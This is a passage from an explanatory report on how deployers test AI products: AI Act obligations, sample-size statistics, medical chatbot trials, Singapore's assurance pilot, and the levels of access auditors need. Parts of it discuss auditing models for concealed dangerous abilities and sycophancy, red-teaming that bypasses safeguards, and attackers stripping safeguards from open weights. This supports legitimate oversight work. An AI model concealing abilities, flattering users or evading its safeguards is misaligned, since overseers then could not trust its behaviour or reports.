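Because the bank builds the system, it will have to show that the system meets the AI Act's high-risk rules once they apply to recruitment. These rules cover risk, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Punzi and colleagues turned them into a checklist of 94 items, with 488 questions for developers of such systems.

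The bank can answer many of the questions itself. For example, it should say which languages its applicants write in and how it checked any translations. It should also explain which parts of a CV it expects to predict good work, and why. To see what influences the score, its staff can remove one item from a CV at a time and score it again. They can also invent applicants with similar qualifications but different backgrounds and compare their scores. None of this requires more than ordinary access to the model.

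Other questions depend on what the developer knows. One is whether the bank can follow the whole calculation behind a score, including the steps inside the model. Recruiters need to understand a score before they can sensibly overrule it, and a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act. The bank could use the model to generate explanations of its own scores, but Punzi and colleagues warn that these may be unreliable.

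Bias raises a similar difficulty. If invented applicants from one region receive lower scores, the bank knows that something is wrong, but to find the cause, it would help to know what the model's training data contained and how the developer checked it for bias. The bank should also state, with evidence, which groups of people the system is not trained to handle properly. Because the bank did not train the model, part of that evidence would have to come from the developer.

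The developer may also change the model after the bank has tested it, so the same CV could receive a different score in April than in March. The bank can keep records, watch for unusual results and repeat its tests, but it cannot prevent the change or inspect the new version's internals. It needs the developer to tell it when the model changes, and preferably what has changed.

Punzi and colleagues compare these needs with the information the law requires developers to hand over, and find that much of what the bank needs goes only to the authorities. The bank is legally responsible for the finished system but has no right to some of the evidence it may need to show that the system complies.

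The Code of Practice's documentation form has no field for a model's known limitations, although they write that developers record them there, so the bank receives even less than they suggest. However, they do not discuss the Code's provision for further requests, which the bank could use to ask for more if the developer has signed the Code. The developer might still reply that how it looked for bias is a trade secret.

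Punzi and colleagues' preferred remedy is the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the bank and its supplier. The AI Office may recommend standard terms for such contracts but had not published any when the paper was written. Other bodies offer model terms, including the Society for Computers & Law and a public procurement group that the European Commission supported. A bank also has lawyers and a large budget, which put it in a better position to negotiate than a small firm.

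The bank could also choose an open-weight model. It could then keep a fixed version, compare any new version with the old one before switching, and use methods that need access to the model's internal workings to estimate which parts of a CV influenced a score. But Punzi and colleagues consider open models hard to interpret, and cite comparisons in which closed models still perform better. The bank might therefore have to accept a weaker model to get better evidence about it.

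The study consists of a legal analysis and a set of questions, which the researchers have not yet tried on a real recruitment system. No job applicants helped write the questions. The researchers do not report asking a developer for the missing facts, so they cannot say how often one would refuse.

More documentation would mostly help the bank choose a model and trace faults it had already found. No developer can tell the bank how well the finished system will sort its applicants. If the program reads 95% of CVs correctly and gives a sensible score to 90% of those, it handles only 85.5% of applicants properly. The developer might be able to estimate the first figure from tests on similar documents. The second depends on the bank's vacancies and on what its recruiters consider a good candidate, so the bank has to measure it.

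## What does evaluation in context find that the developer's tests miss?

The bank has to measure for itself how well its program sorts applicants, and the hospital has to evaluate its letters itself. This evaluation in context, done inside their own systems, takes weeks and keeps doctors or recruiters from other work. If it found only faults that the developer had already found, the hospital would do better to spend the money on interpreters.

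### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts tests of AI into three layers, each covering more of the system's context than the last. The capability layer covers the technical parts, such as the model's answers, its training data and any filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use a product, including whether it works for them and whether they trust it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only when a great many people use the same model.

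For the patient letters, a capability test would measure how accurately the model translates medical text into Somali. A test of human interaction would show whether patients understand the dose after reading the letter, and whether doctors notice mistakes before they sign it. A systemic effect might be that Somali speakers across a region get worse care than other patients, or that hospitals lay off the interpreters who used to catch the errors.

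The scheme comes from safety engineering, where people learned that a system can fail even when each part works. For example, the model may translate notes perfectly while the software sends it last month's notes, an error that more thorough testing of the model would never reveal.

Weidinger and colleagues, who work at the developer Google DeepMind, give developers the main responsibility for capability tests because developers know most about what they have built. They consider the company that builds the product best placed to study how people use it. Governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study systemic effects, since they may have public data and can monitor those effects for years. This division fits the letters imperfectly, because the software firm that builds the product can't study the hospital's doctors and patients unless the hospital cooperates.

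Researchers have concentrated on the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that examined human interaction or systemic effects. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% how people interact with it (some fall under more than one heading). Both reviews cover work only up to about 2023, and they count published methods, not the tests that companies run.

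### How to run the test

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, describes much of the procedure. The hospital and the software firm could adapt the guidance to the letters.

Deployers should begin by writing down the decision they have to make and the harm they fear, which together determine what counts as a failure. A hospital, for example, might need to decide whether a program can write discharge letters in Somali without a second reader, and fear that a patient will take the wrong dose. Asking whether the program is any good is too vague to test. IMDA suggests listing the ways people will use a product and then checking which common risks apply to each. For a medical chatbot that only staff use, it ranks inaccuracy and bias above data leaks.

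Next, the hospital needs real inputs. It should pick old case notes at random from the kind the program will receive, remove the patients' names, and leave abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing pages as they are. It can add rare and difficult cases, but it should count these separately because they would distort the overall failure rate. IMDA accepts artificial cases where real ones are scarce, but invented notes are probably tidier than those written by a tired doctor.

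The hospital should also put the same notes through its current process. A program that makes a serious mistake in 2% of letters is an improvement if the hospital's interpreters make one in 4%, but worse if they make one in 0.5%. Whoever marks the letters should not know which ones the program wrote.

The test should cover the whole product, including the standing instructions, the document search, the filters and the screen where the doctor signs. IMDA recommends also testing the components, even when the final answers look right. A program may give a correct answer after fetching the wrong documents, but it probably won't do so every time.

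Many testers then use another language model to mark the results because it is fast. They should check this grader against human experts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 letters contain a wrong dose. The grader catches 90% of them, which is 18, but also flags 5% of the 980 good letters, which is 49. The measured failure rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and most of the flagged letters are fine. Doctors can sort out the 67 flagged letters in an afternoon. The two bad letters among the 933 that passed are harder to find. If the doctors reread 100 of those at random, they have only about a one-in-five chance of finding either.

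The hospital can then test with real users. Patients can read a letter and explain in their own words what they will take and when. To see whether doctors catch errors before signing, the hospital could plant mistakes in draft letters and count how many the doctors correct, while making sure that none of these drafts reaches a patient.

The hospital should set the limit for release before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the program achieved. It will find little help in choosing that limit. IMDA holds that no pass mark suits every product, and Rismani and colleagues found that published measures rarely come with guidance on thresholds.

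Finally, the hospital has to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model or the software firm changes its instructions. It should keep some of the old cases to compare versions, and add new ones because the firm may have adjusted the program until it passed the old ones. Each case needs several runs, since the same notes can produce different letters.

### What 300 clean results prove

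Suppose doctors check 300 letters, chosen at random from the kind the program will have to write, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the letters are independent of one another, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^300

A program that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing the test. A pass therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a 1% failure rate, the program would fail 10,000 times in a million uses, or for ten patients a day at a hospital that sends 1,000 letters a day.

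A quick way to find this upper limit is to divide three by the number of clean cases.

| Cases tested without a failure | Highest failure rate the test leaves open | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

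IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That may be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but it is far too few for one that answers questions about doses. IMDA also wrongly claims in its guide that roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one failure, and a 99.99% chance requires about 92,000 prompts.

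A sample can also be large enough overall but too small for the patients most at risk. If 3% of the hospital's letters are in Somali, a random sample of 300 will contain about nine of them. Even if those nine have no errors, the failure rate for Somali letters could still be as high as 28%, so the hospital should sample them separately.

Comparing the program with the interpreters takes even more letters. If the interpreters make serious mistakes in 4% of letters and the program in 2%, the hospital would need about 1,140 letters from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few hospitals will mark that many, so hospitals will often have to decide without knowing which is better.

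### When people ask the model themselves

A trial at the University of Oxford tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who consult it (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). The trial gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios each, to handle as if they were at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice.

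Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used any source they liked, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

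The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and in another experiment had GPT-4o play the part of the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have. Without the control group, the researchers might have concluded that the chatbots helped a little.

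Information was lost at two points. First, people left out details, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, well below their rate with the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of these the user never mentioned further symptoms. Second, people failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions people finally listed were hardly more accurate, at 38.7% correct.

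The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models' scores on exam questions did not predict these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. Tests with simulated patients were not much better predictors. Their results were only weakly related to real people's choices of care, and not related at all to the conditions real people named. This is a problem for developers and deployers who hope to save money by replacing volunteers with simulations.

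The trial has limits. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. The participants were not ill and received £2.25 each, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit.

A more recent study suggests that chatbots' medical knowledge is no longer the main problem. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, researchers put patients' questions about vascular disease and surgery to five public chatbots in late May 2026. Of the 110 answers, 107 received the highest mark for agreement with medical guidelines, and none met the criteria for high clinical risk. But the answers were persistently hard to read, and the researchers conclude that the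 scores don't establish that patients can safely rely on the answers. No patients took part, so the study can't show how people would have acted on them.

The developer's scores should predict results better in some products than in others. The letter program passes on the doctor's notes in full, so it doesn't depend on a patient to describe the symptoms. That resembles the condition in which the models did best. Accuracy tests on medical text might therefore be a fair guide to whether the letter is correct, at least in languages the developer has tested, but they would be a poor guide to whether the patient understands it.

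The hospital also cannot assume that the doctor who signs will make up for the model's faults. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Seventeen products in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested products that companies had released or meant to release, whereas the Oxford trial used a chat window that its researchers had set up. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The pilot required tests of the finished product, not just the model, by an organisation that had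 neither built nor deployed it.

The products included a hospital's summaries of medical reports, a bank's emails to wealthy clients and an airport chatbot. Twelve were for staff and five were for the public. A person took part in the process in 12 of the products. Inaccuracy was the most common priority, for 15 products, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, for nine each.

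The deployers looked for many faults that a developer could hardly define in advance. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered, and which questions those are depends on what the airport wants it to discuss. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves customers of Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried that its answers would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia, so its tester wrote attacks for that setting.

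The closest case to the patient letters was at Changi General Hospital, where a program summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. The testing firm Softserve added two tests to the obvious one of comparing the final summary and recommendation with an expert's. It compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct ones, and it ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what recommendation they led to. These tests can show whether a wrong recommendation came from misreading the report or from a later step. They need only ordinary code, so they don't depend on a language model's judgment.

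The AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard score for summaries may weight every fact equally. A summary of a colonoscopy report that leaves out the number of polyps could be useless even if everything else is right, but a developer's summarising benchmark would probably count the omission as a small mistake.

Ready-made benchmarks were of little use except for general risks such as toxic content. Testers used them for five products, compared with nine for test cases written for the product and ten for simulations of unusual situations. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, also treats leaderboard benchmarks as a starting point, since a model that does well on them may fail once a company connects it to its own data and search tools.

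Finding suitable test cases was the most common difficulty, which 13 of the 17 pairs reported. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical records, needed experts to re-annotate some of them. In most cases, testers had time for only a few hundred cases, so even a perfect result could not have ruled out a failure rate of around 1%. Two of the firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

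The pilot doesn't show how much such testing finds, because the organisers did not ask to see the results. It gives no failure rates or count of faults that the underlying models' developers had missed. The participants are also not neutral, since the testers sell this service and the deployers agreed to let outsiders examine their products, which a company with a poor product might not do. The pilot is good evidence of what deployers want to test and how hard that is, but the Oxford trial is much better evidence that tests of the model alone can mislead.

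### Who can afford it, and who decides what is right

Many of the pairs in the pilot spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds. That seems manageable for an airport. But if a bilingual doctor needs ten minutes for each letter, 300 letters take 50 hours, and 30,000 letters take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The hospital would have to repeat at least some of this work after each update. A village surgery could not do even the 300-letter test, and may have no Somali-speaking doctor.

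Shared test kits save a small deployer some programming, but not the work of collecting test cases and deciding what a good answer is. AI Verify Foundation offers an open-source toolkit called Moonshot, and IMDA is adding recommended benchmarks to it. In January 2026, IMDA's benchmarks for Singapore's law and for general facts about the country were still in development. IMDA plans none for biased decisions or data leaks, because these depend too much on the product.

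Sector bodies could do more of that work. A national association of hospitals could collect anonymised notes in 20 languages and pay for the marking once. If 40 hospitals using the same version of the letter program each checked 300 letters and none found a failure, the 12,000 results would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.025%. That average could hide a higher rate at one hospital with unusual patients, but pooling is the only affordable way for most hospitals to learn anything about rare failures. Public bodies can also bring together expertise that no single deployer has. In late 2024, IMDA and its partners had experts from nine Asian countries test models in their own languages, and they found cultural bias in everyday use as well as in deliberate attacks.

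Deployers can also pay outsiders to test for them. Singapore has turned its pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) reports that the scheme has connected companies with specialist testers since July 2025. This helps a firm that has money but no expertise, but it does less for the village surgery. Paying testers also creates a conflict of interest, since a tester that fails too many products may lose customers. Some participants in the pilot wanted an accreditation scheme for testers, which might keep out incompetent ones but would not remove the incentive to please whoever pays.

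Experts disagree about what a good answer is, and more money can't solve that. Bean and colleagues avoided the problem by revising their scenarios until the doctors were unanimous, but a hospital can't revise its patients' cases. Even measures that seem technical depend on a choice of definition. A measure of "faithfulness" may count a letter as faithful if the notes support everything in it, or if nothing in it contradicts the notes. A letter that adds "drink plenty of water" passes only under the second definition. The hospital can reduce disagreement by asking narrower questions, such as whether the dose matches the prescription. Where doctors still disagree, it should record the disagreement instead of averaging their ratings. Weidinger and colleagues add that what counts as safe enough is a question of values, and they want legitimate institutions or fair public deliberation to settle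 it, with a voice for the people affected.

If every hospital defines failure for itself, a buyer can't compare a 2% failure rate at one hospital with a 4% rate at another. Participants in the pilot wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same product. But complete standardisation would defeat the purpose of local testing, because the test would then be much like the developer's benchmark. A sensible compromise would be for hospitals to share a set of letters with agreed definitions of failure, so that buyers can compare products, and for each hospital to add cases from its own wards to check whether the product works for its patients.

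## How much access do deployers need, and what risks does it bring?

Hospitals that share a set of test letters must each be able to run them on the model in their own product, and the model must stay the same for some time after testing. Their contracts must also let them compare and publish the results. The developer can allow all of this without handing over the model. Some questions, such as whether safety training merely conceals a dangerous ability, require deeper access, which gives outsiders more ways to misuse or copy the model.

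### From a chat window to the weights

| Access level | What a tester can do with it | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window only | Try a few cases by hand | Misuse by anyone with an account |
| API with fixed versions | Run thousands of cases through a product and repeat them later | Misuse on a larger scale, and copying by training another model on the answers |
| Output probabilities and adjustable filters | Measure rare errors, and test the model and its filters separately | Clues to the model's design, and answers that the filters would have blocked |
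| Fine-tuning | Test an adapted model, and bring out hidden abilities | Loss of safeguards, on purpose or by accident |
| Testing before release | Find faults before customers meet them | Leaks about an unreleased model |
| Internal states | Look for the causes of faults, and for knowledge that the answers don't reveal | Reconstruction of parts of the model |
| Full weights | Run any test on a copy that never changes | Copies that the developer can neither monitor nor recall |

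A chat window is a poor way to test a product. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that it can hide filters that distort a tester's impression of the model, and the model behind it can change without notice. The software firm that makes the patient letters needs an API to test the model with its own instructions and documents. If it can also choose the exact model version, it can repeat the test next month and know that any difference comes from its own changes or from chance.

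Output probabilities make some rare errors much easier to measure. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model is writing a letter from a set of notes and, when it reaches the dose, gives the right number a probability of 99.9% and a number ten times too high 0.1%. A tester who saw only finished letters would have to generate about 3,000 from the same notes to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. With the probabilities, the tester can read the risk from a single letter, though only for those notes and that wording. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture.

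Deployers also need access to the filters. If a deployer asks the model for a letter about an overdose and gets nothing back, it needs to know whether the model refused to write the letter or a filter blocked it, because the remedies differ. But a tester who can switch the filters off can also get harmful answers, and a leaked record of what the filters miss would help an attacker.

A firm that fine-tunes a model has to test the result. Auditors fine-tune models to check for hidden knowledge. If a little extra training makes a model answer questions about weapons, it probably had the knowledge already. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override safeguards even in closed models, and even when the customer means no harm.

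Testing before release is defined by when someone gets access, so a developer can combine it with any of the other levels. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of systemic risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But if evaluators get more time, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they tested.

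Internal states are the numbers a model computes between receiving a request and producing an answer. Auditors search them for signs of what the model represents, such as whether it treats a statement as true. Anyone who sees enough of these numbers may be able to recover some of the model's weights.

### Structured access and the black-box argument

The debate about access began with researchers asking which models and code to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this was the wrong question for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no partial set of instructions enables only the good ones. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute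 online could use it in full.

Shevlane's alternative was to let people use a model without giving them the information to recreate it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls who uses it and for what. It also prevents users from altering or copying the model, since they could otherwise remove those controls. If a use turns out to be dangerous, the developer can end access, whereas it could not recall a published file.

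In one of Shevlane's examples, a developer does not want its model used for medical diagnosis. It could leave medical texts out of the training data, or keep them in and turn away customers who want to diagnose patients. The second approach produces a model that is better at writing patient letters for a hospital. But the developer then decides which medical uses are acceptable, and it may know much less about medicine than the hospital does.

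Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model spreads power less than people assume. Publication lets everyone use the model but gives them no say in how others use it, and the already powerful may benefit most. For example, employees can't use surveillance software on their boss. The second reply is persuasive for surveillance, but less so for a translation model, which a small clinic could use just as well as a ministry. The first reply depends on somebody setting the rules, but European and American law still leaves most decisions about customers' access to the developer.

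*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access rather than a choice between open and closed: fully closed, released in stages, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open models are easier for outsiders to examine but harder for their developers to control. A model may not stay at an intermediate level. In 2022, Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, which leaked 12 days later. Solaiman also found that large companies had become more closed since 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

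AI companies increasingly invited outsiders to test their models, usually through black-box access, which lets testers send requests and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this is too little for a serious audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the rarest and worst failures are the easiest to miss. Testers also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of its filters, and they learn little about why something went wrong.

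Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but finding no difference reveals little about how the model would answer other questions. An auditor who can see the model's internal states can try to train a simple program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model may not represent the user's politics, in which case it can't adapt to them. This is stronger evidence, though a better program might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

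Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and internal test results. To limit leaks, auditors could run their tools through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Industry has resisted deeper access. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

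*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and examines when auditors need more. Black-box audits produce results that reflect how the system behaves in practice, work for any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who argue only that the minimum is not enough.

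How much access deployers need depends largely on who chooses the model's inputs. A hospital that uses a model to write letters from doctors' notes can test it on a random sample of those notes, which gives good evidence of how often the letters are wrong. A random sample is nearly useless to an auditor checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the auditor has to expect an attacker to search for the one wording that works.

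Solaiman and colleagues (2025) add that permission to use a model is of little use to people who can't afford it, can't understand it or speak a language it doesn't support. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B is free to download, but running it in compressed form takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 at the time. Running it at its original precision took at least $300,000 in chips alone. Hosting companies charged $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million tokens of output. If a hospital used a hosted copy to write 1,000 letters a day, each with 2,000 tokens of notes and instructions and 500 tokens of text, it would pay $18 a day, and $200,000 would last about 30 years.

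Smaller models are much cheaper to run, and some fit on a personal computer. But Somali was not among the documented languages of any of the four leading models, two open and two closed, that Solaiman and colleagues compared. A model may handle a language its documentation omits, but owning the weights would not improve its Somali.

### What an auditor needs and what a deployer needs

Charnock and colleagues build on the black-box argument by defining three levels of access for audits of dangerous abilities. They use these levels to interpret the Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

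At the lowest level, auditors question the model and receive basic information about it. This may be enough for a minor update. The middle level adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and a limited view of the internal states, and suits a model that is clearly more capable than the previous one. At the highest level, auditors can examine and change the internal states and receive detailed information about the training data and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would use this level when a model's abilities have increased sharply or when the decision to release it depends on the result. The European Commission has not adopted this scheme, and the researchers expect the standards to change.

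An ordinary deployer needs less access to the model's internals but more continuity. To test the patient letters, the software firm and the hospital need an API, a fixed version of the model, permission to run a few thousand cases, and notice before anything changes. If the firm fine-tunes the model, it also needs to test the adapted version. Output probabilities would help the firm find letters in which the model nearly wrote a different dose. Neither organisation has much use for the model's internal states, because few of its staff could interpret them and it can't repair the model.

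The hospital would also benefit from knowing how much of the training data is in each language. Charnock and colleagues reserve this information for the highest level of access, because details about the data could help competitors copy the developer's methods.

Giving every customer an auditor's access would also be impractical. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, limits on what each person can see, confidentiality agreements and a member of staff to manage each evaluation. A developer can do this for five auditors but hardly for 5,000 hospitals. It makes more sense for a few auditors to examine the model deeply and publish what they find, while deployers test their own products. However, auditors who test for dangerous abilities check whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Deployers will learn little of use from audits unless somebody also pays auditors to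 investigate ordinary faults, such as confusing doses in certain languages.

### Permission to test and to publish

A customer with technical access to a model may still lack permission to test its safety. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the terms of seven leading developers and found that they prohibited much of what a safety tester does, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce hate speech. The bans were meant for malicious users, but a developer could also use them to close a researcher's account or sue the researcher.

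Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. One belonged to the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without explanation, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Southen is one of the paper's authors, and much of its other evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They admit that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people the rules deterred from testing at all. Those who did test reported choosing milder problems to study, or sharing their findings only with friends.

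Checking the doses in 300 letters is unlikely to break such rules. But the software firm should also test whether someone could trick its program into recommending a lethal dose, and the developer's monitoring system may flag that test as an attack. If the developer suspended the account, that could stop both the test and the letter program the hospital already uses.

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue people who test its models in good faith, for instance under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least offer a fair appeal. In return, testers would report faults promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer could not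 reserve the right to be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues respond that the protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who misused a model would lose it. That works for research on most faults, but it is a weak defence against someone seeking help with a weapon, who would have the answer before anyone reviewed the case. Their other suggestion, that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, is better suited to tests involving weapons.

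After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security research to cover "academic model safety research" and research into model vulnerabilities. It was unclear whether this covered a company testing its own product. These policies date from early 2024, and developers can change their terms at any time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still treats safe harbours as a goal yet to be achieved, and suggests that developers offer them by contract without waiting for legislation. Developers would publish explicit permission to test, provide a channel for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against people who find faults.

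Deployers could ask for similar terms in their own contracts, including the right to publish failure rates. A large hospital group might get them, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms. It could then find that a model is bad at Somali and not know whether it is allowed to warn anyone else.

### When the model changes or disappears

An evaluation covers only one version of a model. If the developer replaces the model the day after the hospital has checked its 300 letters, without telling anyone, the hospital's reassuring report will describe a model it no longer uses.

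The hospital can guard against unannounced changes by regularly rerunning old cases. If an update raised the rate of serious errors to 2%, a set of 100 letters would have an 87% chance of showing at least one. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance would be only 39%. At ten minutes a letter, each check would take a bilingual doctor almost 17 hours, so the hospital might use a program to compare the doses every night and have a doctor read the letters less often.

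A fixed version solves most of this problem, but the developer can still change a filter that runs outside the model without changing the version number. A fixed version also keeps its known faults, so the firm eventually has to choose between a model it has tested and a newer one that may be better.

The developer will eventually retire the old version. If it announces the date well in advance, the firm can run the same letters through both versions and compare them, so the old results remain useful as a baseline. If the old version disappears before the new one is available for testing, the firm can compare only with the letters it saved, and can't check how the old model would have handled a new case. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers want continued access to an unchanging model for similar reasons, and Charnock and colleagues add that without it nobody can independently repeat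 a published evaluation.

A developer can also cut off a particular customer. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, an AI programming tool, after SpaceX had bought the company. SpaceX also owns the developer of the rival Grok models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final day, giving Cursor about eleven weeks' notice.

Such a decision can make the results of a careful evaluation useless, even though neither the model nor the product has a fault, because the customer can no longer use the model it tested. The customer can still apply its test cases and agreed definitions of failure to another developer's model. Eleven weeks may be enough for a large software company to do that. A small firm would have to find a replacement, rewrite its instructions, and find doctors to mark hundreds of letters, and the hospital would then have to approve the result.

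Deployers that run their own copy of an open model avoid all of this, but they have to find out about faults and install corrections themselves.

### Copying, misuse and weights that nobody can recall

Some measures that protect developers also hinder honest testing. A competitor can copy much of a model's behaviour through distillation, but this takes many requests, so Shevlane suggests limiting their number. A hospital association running a test with 30,000 letters also needs many requests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically meaningful results. A developer could raise the limit at little risk for customers who explain what they are testing, since 30,000 medical letters would be of limited use to someone copying a general-purpose model.

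Misuse is harder to weigh because it depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues explain that once a model's weights are public, attackers can remove its safeguards by further training or deleting the code that enforces them. Attackers can also study the open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so the release can affect customers who never downloaded it.

No one can undo such a release. Websites that host models can remove a copy, which stops casual users, but determined users will find another.

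Open weights let a hospital use a model without patients' records leaving its own computers, which no API can offer. Bengio and colleagues judge that when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk of releasing it. A model that writes patient letters doesn't need dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a virus or break into a bank.

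Open models keep improving. On common benchmarks, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. A developer can argue that its release adds little to the risk from models people already have, and the next developer can say the same. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 2%, the total would rise by 22%, although no single release looked serious. Keeping weights private does not remove the danger, because someone might steal them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft by December 2025, but they warn that current security may not stop the most capable attackers.

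### One model with different safeguards

In 2026, leading developers began to sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, but OpenAI lets a small group of testers use its full abilities in this field. Anthropic sells one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards.

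Shevlane proposed such tiers in 2022. Without them, everyone would get the same version, so the developer would have to either deny security experts a tool they need or give it to criminals as well. Tiers also let the developer start with a few customers and add more as it learns what they do with the model.

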